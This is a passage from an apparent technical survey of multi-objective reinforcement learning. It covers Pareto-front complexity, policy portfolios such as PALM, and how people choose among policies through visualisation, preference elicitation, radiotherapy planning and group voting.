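Mandow and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by altering Deep Sea Treasure, which meets all four conditions. Their submarine can move only right or down, and when both moves are open it drifts the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. They solved versions that used only the first few columns of the grid.

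| Columns | Undominated vectors without drift | With drift, exact | With drift, rounded to 0.02 | With drift, rounded to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 56 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,542 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 6 | 34,243 | 143 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | Unfinished after 96 hours | 491 | 108 |

The last two columns come from their remedy, limited precision. It follows White's procedure but rounds every vector before pruning, so that nearly equal vectors merge. With precision ε and n steps, a state can hold at most ((R·n + 1)/ε)^(q−1) vectors. For rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps and a precision of 0.1, the limit is 110 vectors with two objectives and 12,100 with three.

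The rounded fronts lie close to the exact ones. With six columns, the exact set has a hypervolume of 252.6 and the most coarsely rounded set has 253.0. No real set of policies can have a larger hypervolume than the exact front, so rounding must have slightly overestimated the returns of some policies. With rounding, the program still has to combine the vectors of every possible next state. On a 5 by 5 grid where the agent could move in any direction and 5 per cent of moves were random, it finished within twelve hours only when it rounded to whole numbers.

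### What makes the front hard to compute

Listing the whole set takes time at least proportional to its size. Even a single question about the set can be hard. In 2006, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Thomas Henzinger studied tasks with several discounted rewards and asked whether any policy achieves a given value vector. If policies may choose actions at random, a program can answer this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the task's size. For deterministic stationary policies the question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

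The ten jobs show why. Suppose their sizes are arbitrary instead of powers of two, and the agent must earn half of the total on each objective. It then has to split the jobs into two groups of equal total size, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. An agent that may flip a coin between the two extreme plans gets half of each total on average without having to find a split.

Approximation can reduce the size of the set. In 2000, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that for a fixed number of objectives there is always an approximate front of polynomial size, provided the scores are positive and not astronomically large. They divide the range of each objective into bands, with the top of each band 1 + ε times its bottom, and keep one vector from each occupied combination of bands. For scores from 1 to 1,023 and ε = 0.1, that makes 73 bands. With two objectives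 we need at most 73 vectors, one per band of the first objective, and with three we need at most 73², or 5,329. The set can be much smaller than these limits, as with the ten jobs, which needed only ten plans.

A small set can exist without a program being able to find it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that a program can find one efficiently exactly when it can efficiently answer a looser version of the question put to IPRO's oracle: given a target, either return a policy that meets it or confirm that no policy beats it by a factor of 1 + ε on every objective. This is often feasible when policies may choose actions at random. In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský approximate the front for long-run average rewards in time polynomial in the size of the task and in 1/ε. Their method can also impose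 guarantees, such as a 95 per cent probability that an investment policy avoids a long-run loss. Its running time is still exponential in the number of objectives.

### A portfolio for every weighting

Weighted sums can also call for more policies than anyone wants to train. A language model that several reward models score for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour may have a different best version for every weighting. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, settle for a portfolio, a small set with a nearly best policy for each weight vector. They score a policy by

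J_w(π) = w·V(π) − f(π)

where f is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If opt(w) is the best achievable score, an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio contains, for every w, a policy with

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·opt(w) − δ

The PALM algorithm first builds a grid of weight vectors. It sets the largest weight to 1, gives each of the others a value from the list 0, α, α(1 + μ₀), α(1 + μ₀)² and so on up to 1, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The steps grow with the weight because a change from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles an objective's influence, while a change from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it by only 10%. The smallest positive value, α, keeps the grid from becoming endlessly fine near zero.

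PALM uses a lazy search to avoid training a model for every grid point, which would be enough but would take far too much compute. For each grid point, the search tracks the best score of any policy found so far and an upper limit on what an unknown policy could score. The limit can come from the straight-line ceiling used in optimistic linear support, or from the fact that a small change in the weights can change the best score only slightly. PALM trains a new policy only where the gap between the best score and the limit exceeds the tolerance, starting with the largest gap.

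With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the errand agent's search stops after three training runs instead of five if it finds A, D and B in the same order as optimistic linear support did. At the widest gap remaining after those three runs, the best known score of 6.15 is more than 80 per cent of the ceiling of 7.31.

The last stage removes policies that the others can replace. PALM repeatedly keeps the policy that is good enough for the most grid points not yet covered. For the errand agent, it keeps B first, because B is within 20 per cent of the ceiling at every weight on hours above about 0.35. D covers the rest, so PALM drops A. An owner who cares only about hours then gets 8 instead of 10, the largest loss the tolerance allows.

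### The bound and the measurements

With d objectives, an overall tolerance μ split equally among the three stages, and a perfect trainer, the portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where the logarithm is the natural one. At μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1 this is 96 policies for two objectives and 6,926 for three. The grid with these settings is smaller than the bound, at 53 and 2,107 weight vectors.

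The accompanying guarantee is very weak at these settings. The theorem gives ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3dαR + 2μF, where R is the largest total reward over all objectives that any policy earns, ignoring signs, and F is the largest penalty. With two objectives and no penalty, the owner is guaranteed only 40 per cent of the best score minus 0.6R. No weighted score can exceed R, so this guaranteed score is always negative, and a policy that earned nothing would meet it. Reducing the errors to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1R would require μ = 0.05 and a much smaller α, which would raise the bound on the set's size to about 990 policies for two objectives and 880,000 for three.

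The case for small portfolios therefore rests on the experiments. Kim and colleagues tested four tasks. For the maths and HelpSteer tasks, they fine-tuned a model for each weighting they tried. For the other two, they took existing models, each trained on a single objective, and mixed their next-word predictions according to the weights. The gap is the portfolio's largest shortfall, across 20 to 200 test weightings, compared with a model made specially for each weighting. The last column shows the result for the same number of evenly spaced weightings.

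| Task and objectives | Grid points | Weightings tried | Policies kept | Worst gap, PALM | Worst gap, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers (2) | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety (2) | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Assistant (3) | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer (4) | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

These portfolios are small and so are the gaps, but the comparison favours PALM because even spacing trains only the policies it keeps, whereas on HelpSteer PALM had more than twice as many models to choose from. When Kim and colleagues gave an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning, it did as well as PALM on the safety task with three or four policies, though PALM was generally better elsewhere. They report that the search avoided 99.92 per cent of the training runs on HelpSteer, but that figure is relative to training 14,911 models, which nobody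 would have done. On the maths task, the search avoided 20 per cent of the runs.

The right size for the set depends on how much the objectives conflict. On the maths task, a single policy came within 7.8 per cent of the best for every test weighting, but on the safety task a single policy left a gap of 44 per cent. On HelpSteer, the gap was 17.6 per cent with two policies, and it took five to reduce it to 6.8 per cent.

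Like the other methods, PALM has trouble with large numbers of objectives. HelpSteer's reward model scores 19 qualities, and Kim and colleagues chose four that overlapped little, including coherence and safety. The resulting portfolio did only moderately worse when they tested it with weights on all 19. They also prove a bound for owners who care about any small subset of the objectives, but it requires a grid for every combination, and there are 3,876 ways to choose four qualities from 19.

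### A portfolio for ideas of fairness

The same group had earlier built portfolios for a different kind of disagreement. In Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, each objective is the welfare of one person or group, and the open question is how to combine them fairly. They use the p-mean:

M_p(x) = ( (x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N )^(1/p)

At p = 1 the p-mean is the ordinary average, and at p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare. As p falls, people who are badly off count for more, and at −∞ only the worst-off person counts. Suppose one policy gives two people 9 and 4, and another gives them 6 each. The averages are 6.5 and 6, so the unequal policy scores higher at p = 1. The geometric means are both 6, so the policies tie at p = 0, and for any p below 0 the equal policy scores higher.

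An α-approximate portfolio contains, for every p up to 1, a policy whose p-mean is at least α times the best possible. (This α is unrelated to PALM's grid.) The algorithm begins with a very low p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for the highest p at which that policy is still good enough, trains a new one there, and repeats until it reaches 1. In the example with two people, the equal policy earns 92 per cent of the best average, so it alone would be a complete portfolio at α = 0.9.

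The portfolio's size grows only in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The number of people doesn't appear, because all of the disagreement is about one number, p. Weightings of d objectives leave d − 1 numbers open, and PALM's bound grows exponentially with them. The p-means get this advantage by treating everyone alike, so they are no use to an owner who thinks one objective should count double. They also require every reward to be positive.

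Kim and colleagues tested the method on distributing aid to twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster, on a programme of health calls to mothers in India, and on a simulated taxi with four routes. They compared it with a search that needs less computation, has a fixed budget, and always explores next where the portfolio seems weakest.

| Task | Policies | Solver calls | Worst share of the best | Solver calls, cheaper search | Worst share, cheaper search |
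|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 5 | 62 | 1.000 | 5 | 0.921 |
| Health calls | 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 7 | 0.990 |
| Taxi | 10 | 144 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.92 |

No portfolio had more than ten policies. However, each solver call only picked the best policy from a pool that the researchers had already trained. If every call were a new training run, the taxi portfolio would take 144 runs to produce ten policies. Training errors also broke the guarantee in the taxi experiment. With α set to 0.9, the algorithm returned eight policies whose worst share was 0.87, below the guaranteed 0.9.

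### Training, storing, testing and serving

Researchers usually count training runs, but whoever operates the system also has to store the policies, test them and keep them available. The resources needed for training, storage, testing and availability don't grow at the same rate.

| Approach | Training | Storage | Testing | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for fixed weights | One run | One model | One model | Train and test again |
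| PALM's HelpSteer portfolio | 11–12 runs | One model and five small add-ons | Five models | Switch to another policy |
| Preference-conditioned network | One longer run | One model | One model with endless possible settings | Enter the new weights |
| Mixing models word by word | One run per objective | One model per objective | Endless possible settings | Enter the new weights |

The count of 11 or 12 runs excludes tuning PALM itself. Kim and colleagues tried five settings of the search on HelpSteer, which would take 42 runs if none of them shared a model. Each run went through nearly 10,000 prompts.

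Storage is a small burden by comparison. A model with three billion parameters, the size Kim and colleagues fine-tuned, takes up about 6 gigabytes, so five complete copies need about 30. For HelpSteer they trained small add-ons to a single shared model, which take up far less space. Serving is a bigger burden, because a provider with five complete models has to keep all five loaded or make users wait while one loads. Mixing models word by word avoids new training, but it requires running every model for every word. Kim and colleagues cite storage and serving as reasons to want few policies, but they didn't measure the burden of either.

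Testing may be the largest expense, since it can involve people reading answers or trying to provoke bad ones. Reward scores are a poor substitute for this. In one of PALM's examples, a user asks whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model answered that it depends on your perspective when all the weight was on one reward, and that it is not wrong when all the weight was on the other. With about 70 per cent on the first reward and 30 per cent on the second, it answered that people generally consider it wrong. A tester who had seen only the first two answers would not have expected this. A portfolio limits how many models people have to test, whereas a preference-conditioned network can behave differently at any untested weighting.

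We can use the HelpSteer figures to compare the cost of a portfolio with that of retraining. Let T be the cost of a training run and E the cost of fully testing a model. The portfolio costs 12T + 5E, and a single policy that we retrain after each of c changes in the weights costs (1 + c)(T + E). If testing is free, the two cost the same after 11 changes. If a test costs as much as a training run, the portfolio is cheaper from the eighth change. If a test costs ten times as much, the portfolio is cheaper from the fifth. In return, the owner accepts a gap of up to about 7 per cent.

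Retraining also rarely succeeds at the first attempt. Li and colleagues point out that an objective with large rewards can dominate the sum even when its weight is small, so a person may have to adjust the weights several times to get the right balance. If each change took three attempts and testing is not counted, the portfolio would require less total training than retraining from the fourth change onward.

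The advantage disappears if the task changes as often as the weights do. A new booking site, a corrected reward model or a new base model can outdate all the stored policies at once, and replacing them takes 12 runs instead of one. Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, argue that the time spent computing policies is often negligible when the problem rarely changes. Their exact method can take time exponential in the number of states, so they also offer a faster heuristic.

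Starting from an old policy reduces the training needed for a new one, but theory supports this only for small changes. In their work on fairness, Kim and colleagues prove that when p rises to q, the old policy falls short of the new best by at most (q − p)·U·H·κ·ln κ, where U is the largest reward per step, H is the number of steps, and κ is the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. Since no policy can earn more than U·H in total, the bound for κ = 10 is informative only when p moves by less than about 0.04.

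## How can a person choose from hundreds of policies?

A portfolio is short enough to read in one sitting, but it suits only owners who combine the objectives the way its designers assumed. Without such an assumption, the list can be very long. According to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a 2023 survey by Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, while the people who have to decide usually want one.

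### What a table of values leaves out

We compared the errand agent's policies by reading a two-column table, which is much harder with more columns. Osika and colleagues think the trade-offs can be overwhelming with as few as three or four objectives. They cite a 2022 study in which Bianchi Dy and colleagues found a limit on the number of dimensions a person can consider at once.

A value vector also doesn't show how a policy achieves its values. Policy B2, from the second section, has the same value vector as B but uses different shops, which would matter to an owner who distrusts one of those shops. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a version of Deep Sea Treasure that has treasure on both sides of the map. Two policies next to each other on the Pareto front can send the submarine in opposite directions. The direction would matter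 a great deal if the submarine were a naval vessel and one side belonged to another country, but neither the time taken nor the value of the treasure shows which way it went.

The designers could add the direction as a third objective if they knew in advance that it mattered, but often they don't. Mone and colleagues instead look for unexpected differences in behaviour after training. They record 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network turns each run into a list of numbers, so that similar runs get similar lists. Averaging the lists gives each policy a position in a "behaviour space". The program then flags pairs of policies that are close in value but far apart in behaviour. A person has to look at each pair and decide whether the difference matters.

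### Charts, patterns and scenarios

The 2023 survey divides the available aids into three established families and a group of newer ideas.

| Family | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Charts of the whole set | Clutter when there are many solutions or objectives |
| Mining the set | Groups of similar solutions, or rules that separate good ones from bad | Solutions with similar results can have very different designs |
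| Uncertainty exploration | Each solution's results in many possible futures | Little room to adapt when new information arrives |
| Newer work | Interactive charts, explanations, attention to fairness | Few studies of what decision-makers need |

In one of the survey's examples, Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam on the Nile could hold back water that Sudan and Egypt need. A solution sets the monthly release from four reservoirs for 20 years, which makes 960 decisions. A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each solution as a line across all of them. Even in a simplified version of the Nile problem with four objectives, the lines are tangled. Highlighting the best solution for each objective makes the plot easier to read, but those extreme solutions may suit nobody. Another option is a separate scatter plot for every pair of objectives, but four objectives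 need 6 plots and eleven need 55, and it is hard to follow one solution through all of them. Some programs reduce the solutions to two or three dimensions, which distorts the distances between them.

Data mining produces a short description of the solutions instead of a chart. For example, a decision tree can find simple rules that separate the solutions a person likes from the ones she doesn't.

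Two policies with the same average results can carry very different risks, so showing uncertainty requires a different kind of display. *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) describes a tool for governments that must weigh infections against the economic cost of restrictions. At each decision point, the tool computes the best policy for each of a range of weights and shows each policy's predicted costs with uncertainty bands. The government only has to choose its next action from a few levels of restriction, and many of the policies may recommend the same one, which makes the choice easier.

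We don't know how much most of these aids help. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what support they need, and much of the field relies on researchers' assumptions.

### Grouping policies by results and behaviour

If similar policies are grouped together, the owner can choose a type first and an individual policy later. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group them by both results and behaviour. To describe behaviour they use Highlights, a method that finds the moments when an agent's choice matters most. The importance of a state is the gap between the agent's best and worst options there:

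I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the errand agent counts only hours. After opening accounts it can still earn 8, 6 or 1, so the importance of that state is 7. As a guest it can still earn 2 or 0, so the importance is 2.

Osika and colleagues run each policy 50 times, discard repeated states and keep the five most important. These states form the columns of a matrix. The behavioural distance between two policies is the square root of the summed squared differences between their matrices. The distance between their results is calculated the same way from their value vectors.

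Adding the two distances would require somebody to decide how much behaviour counts against results. Instead, an evolutionary algorithm called PAN tries many ways of dividing the policies into groups and scores each division twice, once per distance. The score is the silhouette index, which averages the following quantity over all policies:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a policy's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores near 1 mean the groups are tight and well separated. PAN keeps every grouping that no other grouping beats on both scores, so the owner sees a small Pareto front of groupings before the policies themselves.

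The baseline was k-medoids, a standard clustering method, which grouped the policies by either results alone or behaviour alone. Each figure is the hypervolume of the resulting set of groupings, and the maximum is 4.

| Environment | Objectives | PAN | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 3 | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 2.45 | 1.75 |

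Only the lunar lander shows a large difference. A higher hypervolume also means only that the groups are tidier by the chosen distances. The behavioural distance is crude. It compares states by position, first with first, so two policies with the same five states in a different order count as different. The matrices also leave out actions, so two policies with the same key states have a distance of zero even if they act differently in them.

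The highway environment is easier to examine closely because its set has only 12 policies. The agent drives a car and has to go fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. All 12 policies avoid collisions, so the choice is between speed and keeping right. When the researchers grouped the policies by results and then by behaviour, the two groupings agreed about as often as chance would predict. Videos of the key moments showed habits that don't appear in the scores, such as slowing down during lane changes or leaving a long gap before overtaking.

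One group contained three fast policies with similar scores. Two of them overtook flexibly, but the third always stayed far behind the car in front, which the researchers say could be dangerous on a real road. Even PAN's compromise grouping kept the three together. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical users only one representative policy from each group, but then those users might never see the third policy. They didn't test the method on people and call user studies a critical next step.

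### Explaining a single policy

An owner who has narrowed the set to a few policies may want to know why one of them behaves as it does. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to answer this by removing parts of an agent's experience. They start with a preference-conditioned network and proceed as follows for each weight vector:

1. Record 25 runs and cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps.
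2. Group similar segments with a clustering algorithm.
3. Train a smaller network on all the segments, as a stand-in for the original.
4. Train further networks, each without one of the groups.
5. Compare their scores with the stand-in's.

If leaving out a group raises one score and lowers another, the behaviour in that group probably helps set the trade-off. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot had equal weights on speed and energy saving.

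| Group left out | Typical movement in the group | Speed score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| 0 | Small, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| 1 | Long, fast strides | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| 2 | Long, fast strides | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The results for groups 0 and 2 make sense. Without the slow hops in group 0, the robot is 34 per cent faster and saves less energy, and without the strides in group 2, it is slower and saves more. Group 1 is harder to explain, because the robot also became faster without its long strides. The stand-in was also about 10 per cent slower than the network it was supposed to represent, so part of any explanation may concern the stand-in rather than the network.

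The method also requires many new networks, 15 for three weight vectors on this robot. At a weight of 0.75 on speed, none of the removals changed either score by more than 5 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots but did not test it with people.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports an experiment in which 20 participants saw two kinds of summary of how a team of agents behaves. The new kind helped them answer questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks, but they didn't have to choose a policy.

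### Asking questions

A program can also learn what the owner wants by asking her to compare policies. If she uses a weighted sum, each answer rules out some weights. Suppose she prefers B to D, so her weight on hours is above 5/13, and B to A, so it is below 5/7. B is best throughout that range, so two questions are enough.

An owner with a different utility function could give the same answers and still like C best. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, therefore estimate an owner's utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent almost any smooth function. For every value vector, the model produces an estimate of its utility and a measure of the uncertainty. Similar vectors get similar estimates, so an answer about B also changes the estimates for policies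 with value vectors close to B's.

The model allows for mistakes by adding a random error, with standard deviation σ, to the owner's judgement of each policy. The probability that she picks v₁ over v₂ is then

Φ( (u(v₁) − u(v₂)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two utilities differ by exactly σ, she picks the better policy 76 per cent of the time. No single answer can therefore eliminate a policy. The program shifts its estimates and picks the next policy by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which that policy might beat the current favourite, counting zero if it doesn't. The owner compares the two, and the winner stays for the next round.

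Zintgraf and colleagues also use the fact that more of any objective is always better. For the first five questions, the program starts from a guess that every objective counts equally, which speeds up learning at first but hinders it if kept. The program also adds imaginary comparisons in which every policy beats the worst conceivable result and loses to the best conceivable one.

They also let the owner insert each new policy into a ranked list instead of comparing two policies. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking led to better policies in fewer rounds. With 50 online workers, who had one minute per method to choose among job offers, the methods gave about equally good results. In that minute, workers answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions. Most liked ranking best, though pairwise questions more often made them feel that the program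 understood them. But the workers were following a written description of somebody else's preferences, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps people work out their own.

A test in Amsterdam came closer to real use. The city's traffic department had simulated 256 signal settings for a busy area, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Comparing every pair of these would have taken 2,775 questions. Two of the city's experts used both methods and could stop whenever they were satisfied.

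| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time, pairwise | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time, ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking, and both took longer with whichever method they used first. They chose the same setting when ranking but different settings when answering pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice changed with the method. With only two people, we can't tell which method came closer to what they wanted, or whether they had a settled preference at all.

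### Getting more from each question

Several recent methods try to reduce the number of questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes a program that asks a person how many times better one option is than another. Comparing every pair among 15 options would take 105 questions. The program instead asks the person to compare the current leader with the strongest option it hasn't yet been compared with, then updates the ranking. It stops when there is at most a 10 per cent chance that the leader is more than 5 per cent worse than the best option. In simulations, it asked 11 to 36 per cent fewer follow-up questions than the maximum of two per option. For 15 options, that saves 3 to 11 questions out of 30.

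Other methods change what the person sees. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) deals with systems that add noise to data, which protects individuals but reduces accuracy. It proposes showing the person a whole hypothetical front and asking for her favourite point. Her choice from a front of 100 points is evidence about 99 comparisons between that point and the others. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) turns the person's answers into a decision tree that she can read. In its worked example, three answers about three points produce the rule that she prefers values of the first objective between 0.3 and 0.6. She can object if the rule is wrong, which is hard to do with a Gaussian process.

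The questions can also come during training. In the method that Zeng (2025) presents in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, the user picks a favourite from the current set after each round, and the program continues only with policies whose value on each objective is at least

z − δ√|z|

where z is the favourite's value and δ sets how much slack to allow. With δ = 1, a user who picks B, worth (8, 5), limits the search to policies with at least 5.2 hours and 2.8 points of privacy. That excludes A, C and D. She can still return to an older policy outside the limits, but the program has stopped improving those. On two simulated tasks with three artificial users, this found good policies faster when the user cared mostly about one objective, and it sometimes got stuck on a mediocre one. Zeng points out that artificial users can't change their minds as they learn, which real people usually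 do.

### How clinicians choose a radiotherapy plan

Hospitals have the most experience of choosing from a computed front. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a machine sends beams at a tumour from several directions and varies the intensity across each beam. A higher dose to the tumour usually means a higher dose to the organs around it. Traditional planning resembles hand-tuning a reward. A planner sets weights, a computer optimises the plan, a physician reviews the result, and they repeat this until the plan seems acceptable.

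In radiotherapy, multicriteria optimisation first computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans. The physician then moves a slider for each objective, such as the dose to the brainstem, and immediately sees how the others change. The program doesn't need a stored plan for every slider position because it can blend plans. Doses add up, so half of one plan's beam intensities plus half of another's delivers the average of the two doses. A patient with a blended plan receives that average, whereas an agent that flips a coin to choose between two policies gives its owner the result of one or the other. The machine must then turn the blended intensities into a series of beam shapes, which can make the dose slightly different from what the physician saw.

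*Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy* (David Craft, Theodore Hong and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods on ten patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Staff planned each patient's treatment both ways. Three weeks later, the treating physician compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

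| | Standard planning | Choosing from the front |
|---|---|---|
| Average planning time | 135 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average time for the physician | 4.8 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Preferred in the blind comparison | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The method saves a lot of time overall, and the physician's share of the total grew because the physician now makes the trade-off. The result on quality is less certain because it comes from ten patients at a hospital that helped develop the method, and the physicians judged plans they had approved themselves and may have recognised. All ten patients received the standard plan, so the study provides no evidence about how the method's plans affect health.

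Later studies varied who chose the plan. Roel Kierkels and colleagues (2015) gave the method to inexperienced planners for patients with head and neck cancer and concluded that they could produce high-quality plans efficiently. In *Multicriteria Plan Optimization in the Hands of Physicians*, Birgit Müller and colleagues (2017) had physicians choose plans for 12 brain-tumour and 10 prostate patients. Specialist planners had already chosen plans for the same patients from a Pareto front. Overall quality was similar, and blind comparisons showed no significant preference for either group's plans, but the two groups made different trade-offs. For example, the physicians' prostate plans kept the highest doses to the rectum and bladder lower.

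### How the display can change the choice

People who choose from a set are influenced by the other options in it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding an inferior option can make the option that beats it more popular. Suppose a training error leaves a policy worth (7, 4) in the errand agent's set. Only B dominates it, so B now looks better. Removing dominated policies prevents this, which is a good reason to check an approximate front for them before showing it to anyone. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that the effect mostly appears when people see options as numbers and tends to vanish when they see or experience the options themselves. That is a reason to show people what policies do, as the highway videos did.

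Pruning can't remove people's tendency to choose middle options. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a camera at $170 and one at $240. When another group could also choose one at $470, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera and only 22 per cent chose the cheapest. Policies A and D have the same effect as the expensive camera. They belong in the set, but they also make B and C look like sensible compromises. Designers who train policies for a wider range of weights therefore also change which policies look moderate.

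Having more options makes choosing harder only in some conditions. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) offered shoppers either 24 jams or 6 to taste. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 such experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) found that large sets do make choosing harder when the options are complex, the decision is difficult and people are unsure of their preferences. All three conditions are likely when someone has to choose from a long list of policies.

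Order and defaults can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. In a 2009 study, Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues gave people two to five samples of the same wine and asked for their favourite. People favoured the first. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, compared with 82 per cent of those who had to opt out and 79 per cent of those who had no default. A slider also needs a starting position, and a busy physician or council may leave it close to that point.

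E-NAUTILUS, a method Zeng compares with his own, starts from the worst value on every objective and moves towards the front in steps. At each step, the user picks from a few points that are all better than the last one on every objective. She never has to give up something she already has, so she is less likely to cling to the first good policy she sees. However, each step rules out part of the front.

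None of these experiments involved policy sets, and experts may be harder to sway than shoppers. An easy precaution is to show the person the same set twice, changing the order and starting point the second time, and check whether they pick the same policy.

### When several people must agree

With two objectives and weighted sums, a group can choose by voting. Suppose three members of a household share the errand agent and put weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on hours. Their favourite policies are D, B and A respectively. In two-way votes, B beats each of the others by two to one. This happens because a person's preference between any two policies can change only once as the weight on hours rises, so the member with the middle weight, here 0.4, is always in the majority.

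With three objectives, this can break down. Suppose each of three people cares about only one objective, and the policies score as follows.

| Policy | Hours | Privacy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose three people must choose one of three policies, P, Q and R. Two of them prefer P to R, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer Q to P. Whichever policy they pick, a majority would rather have another. If they vote on two policies first and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Computing a better Pareto front doesn't solve it, since none of the three policies dominates another.

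The group could instead set minimums. If one member of the first household insists on 5 points of privacy and another on 3 hours, only B and C remain. This needs no weights and keeps C as an option, but it rewards people who exaggerate their minimums, and sometimes no policy satisfies everybody. A Pareto-optimal policy can also be unfair. On the Nile, for example, such a schedule can give Ethiopia all the electricity it could want and leave Egypt short of water. Osika and colleagues note that designers usually deal with fairness by setting thresholds or adding it as an objective, and they call for tools that let a group compare several ideas of justice.

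The front may also lack the policy that the group would like best. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares selection from Pareto fronts with direct optimisation of the actors' combined preferences on six design problems, some with several actors. The front contained the best design in three of them. In the other three, that design was on none of the four fronts produced by maximising or minimising each of the two objectives. Pareto dominance assumes that people always want more of an objective, or always less, but in some of these problems an actor's preference peaks at a middle value. The temperature of a shared office is a similar case. If one person likes 19 degrees and another likes 23, the best compromise may be 21, and a system that maximises warmth could discard it.

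## Does the set really leave the values open?

The user decides how much of one objective to give up for another, but only after other people have made several decisions for her. The guide by Hayes and colleagues divides the work into five steps, and she picks a policy in the fifth. In the first four, the designers collect what they know about her utility function, decide which kinds of policy to allow, use both to determine the type of set needed, and choose an algorithm to compute it.

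So far the errand agent's owner has mostly seen A, B, C and D. Other decisions would have shown her a different list.

| Decision | Alternative | Policies she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Which objectives count | Add a third, the accuracy of her bookings | A, B, C, D, E |
| Whether more is always better | She enjoys errands and wants to hand over only about two hours' worth | C, D, E |
| Which utility functions she might have | Weighted sums only | A, B, D |
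| Which policies the agent may use | It may switch policies from month to month | A, B, D and mixtures of them |
| How close an approximation to aim for | Weighted sums, with a loss of up to 20 per cent | B, D |

In the second row, a policy does well on time if it saves close to two hours. C misses that target by one hour, B by six and A by eight, so C now dominates both A and B. D is the only policy that appears in every row.

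The discount factor is also a value judgment. With a factor of 0.9 a month, a loss of privacy a year from now counts for 28 per cent of the same loss today. The owner can't correct this by choosing a different policy from the set, because all the value vectors were computed with the same factor.

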